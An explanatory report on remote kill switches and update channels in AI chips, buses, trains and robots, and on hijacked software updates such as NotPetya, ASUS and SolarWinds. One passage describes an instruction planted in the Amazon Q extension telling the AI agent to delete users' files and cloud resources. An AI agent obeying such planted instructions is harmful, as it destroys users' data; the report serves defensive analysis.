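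*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers several remedies. One is to require a majority for extensions, so that a cheat would need partners, but if there are only three approvers, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Another is to have chips report which version they are running, though a state might move some to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit.

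The third remedy is to keep each signing key inside a device that numbers every signature, remembers what it has signed, and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. Petrie and Aarne say that proving someone didn't sign would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. A single forgotten backup copy would make the proof worthless.

### What a public log adds

A transparency log makes secret signatures less useful. It is a public list of signed updates, and others can detect whether its operator has removed or altered an entry. Devices refuse any update that arrives without proof that it is on the list. A key holder can still sign an update in secret, but must publish it before any device will install it. Chrome and Safari already apply this idea to the certificates that identify websites.

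The log's operator computes a hash of each entry, then hashes the results in pairs. The operator repeats the pairing until a single top hash remains, which depends on every entry, and signs it. To prove that an update is in the log, a server sends a device the other hashes it needs to compute the top hash from that entry. The device does the computation and compares the result with the signed hash. For a log of a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the common size of 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

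A dishonest operator might show one log to the public and a different one to a chosen car. To prevent this, independent witnesses can check and sign each new top hash, and the car can require their signatures too.

Suppose a government compels three of five signers to approve a map that keeps robotaxis out of one district during a protest, and sends it only to cars nearby. The map has enough valid signatures, so the threshold doesn't stop it. If the cars accept only maps recorded in a public log, the two other signers, the city or a journalist can see that an unexpected map exists. If the log holds only hashes, they can tell that someone signed a file but need the file itself to learn what it does.

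A log exposes misuse only if somebody reads it, and it does not prevent misuse. A false street closure could do its damage before anyone noticed the entry. The log also does not record updates that the signers decided not to issue. Because devices wait for proof of publication, the log's operator and witnesses can hold up updates.

### The dispute over kill switches in AI chips

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over its H20 chip. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed US experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

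Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied this in a company blog post that August, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. The post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also opposed proposals in the US to require such features. It mainly argues that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so hackers who gained control of a switch could do a lot of harm outside AI laboratories.

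Nvidia's post cites the Clipper chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency project that offered strong encryption but gave the government a way in. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust the technology less. Nvidia accepts software features such as remote wiping on phones because the user controls them, but it compares a hardware switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

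Advocates of governable chips think the risks from advanced AI may justify some outside control. Petrie and Aarne argue that states are unlikely to trust one another, or any single inspector, with full access to their AI programmes. Chips that check compliance with agreed rules could let a state prove it was following them without revealing its secrets. The proposed design would be open to inspection and is not intended for hidden surveillance or control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that governments convinced of the danger will impose some oversight anyway, and that chip-based oversight could be more private and less dependent on a single state. It also concedes that a government that licenses individual devices could abuse that power.

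The Clipper comparison is a stronger objection to a switch that is secret or controlled by one party than to a published design that needs several signers from different countries. But threshold signing protects only the decision to send an order. Every chip would check that order with the same code, so one mistake could expose them all. The controls might also fail to stop a determined owner. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that the chip accepts unauthorised software.

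Nvidia's denial is about what its chips contain now, and doesn't rule out changing them with an update. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware, the basic software built into a device, might make existing chips need regular permission from the manufacturer or a regulator to run. Chips with secure startup accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. If Petrie and Aarne are right, Nvidia could add a kill switch to some chips it has already sold, and its customers depend on Nvidia choosing not to.

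New hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would take about 4 to 8 years to displace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Older chips without the controls would keep running in the meantime.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is mainly about finding smuggled chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to help stop advanced AI chips from reaching China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, company certifications and ping-based location checks as ways to comply. In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the message and reply together take one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 150 km away.

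None of these methods switches a chip off, but the draft also allows other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves, and disabling a chip is a small technical step from locating it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a "region lock", in which a chip stops working if it cannot show that it is close enough to an approved server. The lock uses the same ping and changes only how the chip responds to a failed check.

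The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would let the US export more chips with less smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the requirements, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said the staff had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

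Nvidia has since moved towards tracking on its own, announcing on November 30, 2026 that it would require cloud companies known as "neoclouds" outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. The tool, which is not a kill switch, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia defended optional software of this kind in 2025, but these customers will have to use it.

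The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3 to include it with two other chip bills. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package, and its final text was due within days.

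## Tests that took vehicles and robots apart to find remote control

Design documents explain how an update channel should work, but finding out what a manufacturer can reach in a vehicle it has already delivered requires examining the vehicle. In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, drove two of its electric buses into a disused mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo. The rock blocked mobile signals, so nobody outside could interfere during the examination.

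One bus was new and came from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, calls Yutong the world's largest maker of electric buses. Ruter named the project Lion Cage. According to Bus-News, Tor Indstøy, who handles risk and threat intelligence at the telecoms company Telenor, and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway helped with it. They wanted to know whether anyone could use the buses' cameras for spying or affect the buses through their internet connections.

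### What the SIM card reached

The Yutong bus contained a Romanian SIM card, which let the manufacturer reach each bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. The connection extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. ScandAsia describes Yutong's access as legitimate maintenance access, so the potential kill switch the testers found was an ordinary update channel rather than a secret entrance. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates.

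The words "in theory" matter because Ruter describes a path to the power system but no trial in which anyone used it to stop the bus. RSIS later left out this qualification and wrote that Yutong could disable the buses "at will". Chapman (2026), in *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'*, made the opposite mistake and reported that Norway's investigation had found a remote shutdown "technically impossible", which was Yutong's phrase.

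Ruter also said that nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers had shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. If taking control means steering and accelerating, this is compatible with Ruter's finding that the buses can be stopped remotely, because an electric bus stops without power even if nobody can steer it.

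The experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them. Ruter doesn't say what an attacker could have done with them, but the platform adds another company to the chain between Yutong's engineers and a bus in Oslo.

Ruter has corrected one of its findings. It first announced that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, so there was no risk of anyone receiving their pictures. In June 2026, Ruter wrote in *How we work with preparedness and security* that the cameras do send images over the internet, but only to the bus operators and through a system installed after the buses were built. Movia had already relied on the first version in a memo reproduced in Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing from Copenhagen's finance department. Movia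 reasoned that nobody could drive the bus remotely because its cameras were offline. That reason no longer holds, but the conclusion may still be right, since a remote driver would also need a connection to the steering and brakes.

### How Ruter limits the connection

The bus's systems are only loosely connected, and all outside contact passes through a single point, so removing the SIM card cuts the bus off. Ruter also decided to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus, and by June 2026 it had introduced a way to do this. It is developing firewalls to keep control local and has promised stricter security requirements in future tenders and tests on more vehicles in 2026.

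Delaying updates gives Ruter some of the blocking power of a required co-signer, but only if its staff can recognise a harmful update. Ruter doesn't explain how they would do that. Software usually arrives in a form that is hard to read, and a few changed numbers in a battery controller might look like routine maintenance.

Even without its SIM card, the bus will accept the manufacturer's software when a mechanic installs it in the workshop. A year after the test, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argued in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem.

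The testers were fairly optimistic about current buses, whose electronic capabilities they compared to those of a 2016 car. They expect the next generation to have more closely connected systems, which will make the outside link harder to isolate. In August 2026, Norway's transport ministry proposed exempting public bus purchases from the zero-emission rule where security requires it (Tu.no, *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet*, 2026). Other governments have gone further and restricted foreign vehicle software, which a later section covers.

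### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the unit that handles outside communication has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that it sends over-the-air updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. It stores data from its buses in the EU on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

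In much of this reply, Yutong argues that nobody can drive the bus from a distance, and Ruter agrees. They disagree about the battery and power supply, which Yutong's list of unconnected systems leaves out.

| Question | Ruter | Yutong | Does the test settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bus receive software over the mobile network? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone drive it remotely? | No | No | Both sides agree |
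| Does the connection reach the battery and power supply? | Yes | Updates don't affect vehicle control | Yes, for the bus tested, if Ruter's account is accurate |
| Does every update need the operator's approval? | No finding | Yes | No |

Who holds update authority depends on whether an update can install without the operator's approval. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, a defence of Yutong in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, quotes the company as saying that it notifies customers of the details of each update and proceeds only after they confirm. If the bus itself checks for that confirmation, the operator can block an update. If the check happens only in Yutong's office, Yutong or an intruder with access to its systems could skip it. Testers could find out by sending the bus an update that no operator had approved and seeing whether it installed, but Ruter reports no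 such test.

Nahverkehrspraxis also points out that Yutong took no part in the test, and criticises the choice of the VDL bus. The test compared a new connected bus with an older one that has no remote updates, so it shows what the connection adds, but not whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also takes over-the-air updates. At the conference where Movia heard their findings, the Norwegian advisers said the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics.

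### One bus and the other 850

About 850 Yutong buses run in Norway, according to heise's *Investigation*. Ruter had more than 100 of them at the time of the test. By August 2026, 305 of the 1,401 buses in Ruter's area were Chinese-built, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. The city had ordered 76 more.

Ruter examined one Yutong bus, with the software it had that summer. Other buses of the same model probably share its design, but buses from one manufacturer can differ a lot between countries. Singapore's transport authority says its 20 Yutong buses cannot receive over-the-air updates, and that authorised staff have to plug in a cable to change their software. A later update could also have expanded or removed access to the power system of the bus in the mine.

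The test also can't establish whether Yutong or the Chinese government has ever intended to stop a bus. The Danish civil protection agency said in September 2025 that it knew of no case of anyone remotely deactivating an electric bus. That makes past misuse look unlikely, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a crisis, when a government might want to use a capability it had left unused for years. Companies have remotely disabled other vehicles, including tractors that Russian troops took from Melitopol in Ukraine, a case covered in a later section.

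### Denmark and Britain check their own buses

In August 2025, before Ruter published anything, Movia asked the civil protection agency whether Chinese authorities could deactivate Chinese buses in Denmark. The agency did not rule this out in its reply, which is attached to the Copenhagen briefing. It advised Movia to consider whether a compromised part shared by many buses could allow an attack on some or all of the fleet, regardless of who made the buses. It also said Movia should judge whether a manufacturer was a high-risk supplier, considering its ownership and laws such as China's 2017 intelligence law.

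Movia had 613 electric buses in daily service, 262 of them made by Yutong, and it expected Chinese-made buses to make up 80% of its electric fleet from the summer of 2027. It has little direct power over the buses because private companies choose, buy and maintain them under contracts that can last 14 years, and Movia cannot demand replacements partway through. Switching to European buses would raise the operators' costs by an estimated 2.2% to 4.5%, or roughly 75 to 150 million kroner a year at 2024 spending levels.

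According to Nordisk Bil, Movia did not plan to repeat Ruter's test and instead reviewed its own and its operators' risk assessments. In September 2026 Movia said it would tighten security (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*). Denmark has therefore acted largely on evidence from one Norwegian bus.

In Britain, the transport department looked into the matter with the National Cyber Security Centre. Press reports in January 2026 said that officials believed China could shut the buses down. The government didn't confirm this, and in March a minister declined to disclose anything before updating Parliament's Transport Committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026).

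The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave the update in a letter of May 22, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises. Just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses are Yutongs. Alexander wrote that staff update the Yutongs' software in a workshop, not remotely, and that the risk is managed. The summary cites assessments by the agency that approves vehicles and advice from the bus industry's trade body, but mentions no physical examination like Ruter's.

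Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, had already given a similar account in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). Pelican said it controls all updates, needs the operator's written permission, and can install them only in person, under a procedure it introduced earlier in 2025. It added that worried operators could unplug the SIM card. So at least some British buses seem to have a mobile connection, and Pelican's procedure may be what stops updates from being sent over it. Changing a procedure is easier than adding a connection. Opening up a British bus would show whether it could still accept an update over the air.

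### The Polish trains that stopped after repairs

Removing a SIM card does not disable a rule already stored in the vehicle. Polish researchers reported such rules in Impuls passenger trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag. The trains had broken down suspiciously for years, often after other companies had serviced them, according to Woźniak in *Newag admits*.

One of those companies was Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), a maintenance yard. When trains it had serviced would not move and it could find no mechanical cause, it hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers. They copied the software from the trains' onboard computers and compared trains that ran with trains that didn't. They made their results public in December 2023.

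Dragon Sector said the software contained hidden conditions that kept power from the motors. In some versions, a train locked itself after standing still for many days, as it would during a major overhaul. Other versions contained the map coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors and locked trains that spent time there. Some checked whether anyone had replaced certain parts. The researchers also found that an undocumented sequence of controls in the driver's cab released the lock.

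These conditions are stronger evidence of purpose than the connection in the Norwegian bus. Every manufacturer that offers remote maintenance needs some connection to its vehicles, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a train to stop working at a competitor's address. However, it isn't clear from the code who wrote or ordered it, and Newag denies putting any such locks in its trains.

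Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw in 2024 for defamation and copyright infringement, according to Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (2024). The copyright case opened on August 28, with Newag demanding almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. According to Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (2024), Newag estimated the harm to its reputation at nearly the same amount.

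In the copyright case, Newag also admitted that the researchers had not modified the software in the trains' onboard controllers. If so, they could not have planted the locks themselves, and anyone who doubts Dragon Sector's findings has to explain how else the locks got there. The admission doesn't show that Newag wrote the locks, since other workshops had also handled the trains, but an outsider would have needed both the skill to rewrite the trains' software and a reason to stop trains at the workshops of Newag's competitors.

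There is still no agreed account of who was responsible. *Hacked Polish Trains* (Railway News, 2025, updated May 2026) still describes the code as "alleged" and the matter as a complex legal dispute. A court could find that the researchers infringed copyright without deciding whether they were right about the locks.

### Robots that report to their manufacturer

Researchers have found undisclosed connections in robots too. The most detailed recent work is on the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) recorded the robot's network traffic over several sessions in September 2025. The G1 connected to servers in China within seconds of starting up, then sent them a report on its physical condition and surroundings every five minutes.

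Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot sent this data without notifying its operator, and argue that this breaks European privacy law. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey mainly of four-legged robots, reports that the data included the robot's joint positions and battery state, and that the robot also repeatedly captured audio.

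The program that handles the G1's over-the-air updates also receives commands, so the 2025 study describes the connection as a channel for both surveillance and control. The evidence for surveillance is stronger, because the researchers watched the data leave the robot. The evidence for control shows that somebody could send the robot a command, but not that Unitree has ever sent a harmful one.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran an AI hacking agent on the robot and had it prepare an attack on Unitree's cloud servers. This shows what an intruder might do after taking over a robot, but is not evidence of anything Unitree did. Mayoral-Vilches works for the robot security company Alias Robotics, and the paper recommends defences that use the same kind of AI agent, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The traffic recordings are easier to check, since anyone with a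 G1 and the right equipment can try to repeat them.

The same paper calls the G1's security design the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot, although they partly broke its encryption. Good protection against outsiders doesn't restrict what the manufacturer can do, and encryption can make it harder for owners to see what their machine is sending.

Unitree's older Go1, a four-legged robot, had a more serious problem. The 2026 survey describes a "backdoor-like state" that allowed remote surveillance without a password or any other check on who was connecting. It also lists a flaw, reported in 2025, that affected four newer models, including the G1. When several models run the same software, a flaw found in one can affect several fleets. The survey found that security varies widely between manufacturers, and reports that many people in the field treat Spot, a four-legged robot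 from the American company Boston Dynamics, as the standard for good security.

Unitree said publicly in September 2025 that it had finished most of the fixes for security problems that users had reported, and would send them out soon. Owners who had disconnected their robots to stop them from sending reports to China would have to reconnect them to receive the fixes over the air.

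## Investigations of hijacked software updates

The Norwegian and Polish testers looked for ways someone could misuse an update channel. Forensic investigators work backwards from an attack to find where the channel failed. In the cases below, attackers got in at one or more of four steps: building, signing, hosting or distribution. Building, the first step, turns programmers' source code into the file that a computer runs.

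Signature checks and threshold signing protect a file after it is built. To protect the build itself, a company can use reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Two or more separate machines build the update and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, something on one of the machines has changed the file. Exact matches take work because ordinary build tools often insert details, such as the time, that differ between runs.

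### The accounting program behind NotPetya

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use to deal with the tax authorities. On June 27, 2017, attackers used its update system to spread NotPetya, a program that scrambled computers' files and demanded $300 to restore them. According to *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, the ransom demand disguised an attack meant to cause damage, and the attackers did all they could to make recovery unlikely.

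Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by security researchers who received logs and code from M.E.Doc's maker, reports that Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine. NotPetya also spread abroad. In 2020 a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, though an indictment is only an accusation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, three victims lost nearly $1 billion in total. One was a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, which lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week.

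The attackers had been preparing for months. ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and found a backdoor, a hidden way to control a computer from outside, in the updates of April 14, May 15 and June 22. On May 18 the attackers used it to try to spread different ransomware, but infected few computers. ESET suspects they infected so few because M.E.Doc's maker had released an update without the backdoor the day before. If so, the company removed the backdoor from most of its customers' computers without knowing it was there.

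On June 27 an intruder logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password and redirected its traffic to another machine. Cisco Talos found that new organisations became infected only during the roughly three hours and 20 minutes that the redirection was active. The damage revealed the attack immediately, but the first altered update had gone out more than ten weeks earlier.

The attackers clearly compromised the update server, but investigators couldn't establish how the backdoor got into the updates. ESET thought the attackers almost certainly had M.E.Doc's source code. Cisco Talos found that the server had also redirected traffic on June 22, the day of the third altered update, but there were no logs for April or May. The attackers may therefore have replaced genuine updates as customers downloaded them, or changed the company's code before the build.

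These two routes need different defences. A signature check would have stopped an attacker who replaced the files on the server, provided the signing key was stored elsewhere. If the attackers changed the source code, the company would have signed the altered update itself. Several signers who checked only the finished file would have signed it too, and reproducible builds would all have contained the backdoor. To stop the attack, someone would have had to notice the change in the code.

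It is also unclear whether M.E.Doc signed its updates. Venafi's *NotPetya Fallout*, a blog post from a company that sells protection for digital certificates, blames the lack of signatures. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in an open-source foundation's catalogue of attacks, lists the signing keys among the things the attackers seem to have compromised. ESET and Cisco Talos don't mention signatures. Either way, checking updates on June 27 would have been too late for customers who already had the backdoor, because it ran whatever commands the update server returned.

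### ASUS Live Update

The computer maker ASUS installs its Live Update program on most of its machines to keep their basic software current. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reported that from June to November 2018, ASUS's own servers sent some customers an altered version of the program with a valid ASUS signature.

Estimates of its reach vary widely. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, counted more than 57,000 of its own users who had installed the altered version, and thought the worldwide total might exceed a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from the EU institutions' computer security team, put the total at about 500,000. ASUS (2019) spoke of "a small number of devices", which is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's count unless ASUS meant only the computers the attackers were targeting. The malicious code checked each computer's network hardware addresses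 against a built-in list, and did almost nothing if it found no match. Kaspersky recovered just over 600 of the listed addresses.

The attackers overwrote part of a genuine ASUS program from 2015, without needing ASUS's source code, and signed the result with the company's certificates, which tie a signing key to a company's name. Kaspersky concluded that they had most likely copied two certificates or taken over an ASUS computer where these were installed. The genuine Live Update files that Kaspersky examined had a different kind of certificate, with stricter rules that include keeping the key in special hardware. The attackers apparently couldn't get access to that certificate. If customers' computers had accepted only updates signed with it, they should have rejected the altered files.

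Threshold signing would probably have worked too, as long as ASUS kept the other keys on separate systems. Reproducible builds would have exposed the altered program if someone had compared it with an independent build, because no ASUS source code would have produced it. The comparison would have had to use the files that customers received, since the attackers had bypassed ASUS's build process.

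ASUS customers noticed a strange update months before experts found the attack. In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical update" from ASUS that had no name or version number. Others tried to investigate, and one sent a file to a virus-scanning site, but it seems to have been the clean updater, not the altered update that the updater had downloaded. When another customer complained in September, someone replying from an ASUS account suggested a virus scan. Kaspersky found the attack on January 29, 2019, when it was no longer active.

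A month after receiving Kaspersky's report, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the two compromised certificates. It had used the two certificates to sign at least 3,000 genuine files, so cancelling them would have made those files look untrustworthy. Carmakers that reuse one signing key across several product lines, a mistake that Medam and Bruce describe, would face the same problem if that key were stolen.

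### SolarWinds

Many US government agencies relied on Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds for monitoring computer networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) attributes the attack on Orion to Russia's foreign intelligence service and describes the main purpose as espionage.

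*SUNSPOT*, a forensic analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a program that attackers placed on SolarWinds' build server. The program waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended. It also checked that the replacement was compatible, because a failed build might have prompted SolarWinds' programmers to investigate. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the official copy of the source code never changed, so a programmer who reviewed it would not have found the backdoor.

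SolarWinds then signed the altered updates and posted them on its website, as FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) documented. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of those customers, because some never installed the update, some ran it on servers without internet access, and the attackers ignored most of the others. The estimate relies on a sample of internet records, and the company had an interest in a low number, though it says US government bodies reached similar figures.

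FireEye, another security company, discovered the attack after it detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and traced the break-in to an Orion update. It told SolarWinds on about December 11, according to *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, CSIS's interview with the SolarWinds chief executive. By then, customers had been receiving or running altered updates for about nine months. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds for much longer. GAO first dated the start of the campaign to September 2019, but its *Cybersecurity* (2022) moved the date back to January 2019.

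A customer who checked the signature on an altered update would have found it valid. Threshold signing wouldn't have helped if all the signers had received their file from the same build server. A second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file and exposed the tampering. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with different login details, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to alter all three builds in the same way, or change the source code they share.

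### Which defence would have stopped each attack

| Attack | Step that failed | Signature checks | Threshold signing | Reproducible builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Hosting, and possibly the source code or build | Only against files replaced on the server | Only against files replaced on the server | Only if the source code was clean |
| ASUS, 2018 | Signing and hosting | No, the signatures were valid | Probably, with the other keys on separate systems | Yes, if someone checked the files customers received |
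| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build | No, the company signed the altered files | No, if the signers relied on one build server | Yes |

Threshold signing and reproducible builds work better together. If each signer builds the update on a separate machine and signs only when the result matches, an attacker has to compromise enough machines to reach the threshold. A robotaxi company, a city and a regulator could share the signing this way, but the company would have to give the other two its source code.

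A map boundary is short enough for a signer to read and see which streets it closes, so nobody needs to rebuild it to check it. Model weights are much harder to check. Repeating a training run can cost as much as the first one, and small differences in the order in which chips do arithmetic usually produce slightly different weights. A regulator could confirm that two copies of the weights are identical, but would struggle to prove that they came from the training data the company described.

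Staged rollouts might not have caught these attacks either. The Orion backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, according to FireEye, and the ASUS code did nothing noticeable on computers that weren't on its list. A company that watched the first few customers for a week would have seen normal behaviour and sent the update to everyone else.

### Altered tools for AI agents

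Many AI agents come as ordinary software, such as a desktop app or a code editor add-on. An agent that writes code can often also run commands and delete files, so anyone who can change its software or its written instructions may be able to make it do these things.

In July 2025 an outsider added a change to the public source code of the Amazon Q extension, which puts Amazon's AI assistant inside a popular code editor. The change contained an instruction for the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon released it to users in version 1.84. Amazon said that an error in the added code kept it from running and that no customers suffered damage. Amazon withdrew the version and issued a clean one.

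The Amazon case is the closest in this section to a hijacked rule update, because the attacker relied mainly on a sentence telling an agent what to do. Amazon's own release process packaged and published the change, so the attacker didn't need to forge anything, and the change would have passed signature and reproducible-build checks. Requiring several signers would have stopped it only if one of them had read the change.

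Attackers can also reach AI companies through software the companies didn't write. Programmers download ready-made code packages from public registries, and a single program may depend on hundreds of them, each with its own author and update channel. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages on npm, the main registry for the JavaScript programming language. According to Datadog, a monitoring software company, a campaign in March 2026 hit the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models from different providers.

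On March 31, 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used package, and used it to publish malicious versions of the package. The malicious versions were online for about three hours, but the first infection came after 89 seconds, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach*. Nobody seems to know the total number of victims. SecurityWeek reported that one security company had found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

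As the programming newsletter Adventures in Nodeland points out, a record of origin like the one PyPI displays can't show that the publisher controlled the account. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release might have stopped this attack, since the attacker is known to have taken over only one account.

### OpenAI's signing certificates

One of the computers that downloaded the malicious Axios package was part of OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac apps, which include ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a notice from April 10, says that the process had access to the company's signing certificate when it ran the malicious code. Anyone who stole the certificate could have signed a fake version of Codex, and users who installed it would have given it the file access they normally give a coding agent.

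OpenAI concluded that the attacker had "likely" not managed to steal the certificate, partly because of the order in which the process ran the malicious code and loaded the certificate. It still replaced the certificate, hired an outside forensics firm, and checked its published apps for unauthorised changes. It reported no sign of misuse. The notice does not include the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check the argument about timing.

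The cause was a configuration mistake. The process fetched a component by a label whose contents could change instead of by exact version, and it had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day wait would have kept out the package, which was online for three hours. But a waiting period works only if someone else installs the package first and notices the problem, and it can delay an urgent security fix.

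Macs show a warning before opening a downloaded app unless Apple has approved it through a process called notarization. OpenAI also worked with Apple to stop new approvals under the old certificate, so a Mac would block a fake app newly signed with that certificate unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. This resembles requiring signatures from two companies, except that the user can overrule it.

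OpenAI waited four weeks before cancelling the old certificate completely, because cancelling it at once could have blocked new installations of its genuine apps. Users had until May 8 to update, after which older versions would receive no more updates and might stop working. A company recovering from a possible theft may therefore end up disabling some of its own software.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a similar attack five weeks after the first notice, this time through another npm package. It was part of a campaign that investigators call Mini Shai-Hulud. The attackers used two employees' computers to reach some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and took what the company calls "limited credential material". Those repositories contained signing certificates for its Windows, Mac and iPhone apps. The notice doesn't say outright whether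 the certificates were stolen, but OpenAI replaced them and said it had found no malicious software signed with them. Mac users had to update again by June 12.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun phasing in stricter package settings, including a minimum age. The two computers hadn't yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. A staged rollout of a security fix leaves machines exposed until the fix reaches them.

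### Would the same attack work on a robotaxi fleet?

The attackers in these cases stole information, collected passwords or destroyed data. None changed a speed limit or map boundary on a vehicle fleet, so applying the evidence to robotaxis requires an inference.

That inference is reasonable because a robotaxi company also builds, signs and hosts its updates, and an intruder on its build server could alter driving software much as the SolarWinds intruders altered Orion. Keeping the company's systems secret would offer limited protection. The SolarWinds intruders had at least nine months to study how SolarWinds worked before they tested their method. The hospital case shows that a hijacked update can disrupt physical services even when the updated software is unrelated to them.

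But a robotaxi fleet would be a harder target in some respects. A company that owns all its cars knows which software each should be running, while ASUS didn't control its customers' laptops. If the fleet uses a design like Uptane, an intruder may need keys from two repositories. Changes in driving behaviour are also easier to notice than stolen files. Passengers and police would soon notice if cars began entering closed streets, though they might not notice a speed limit that was 5 mph too high.

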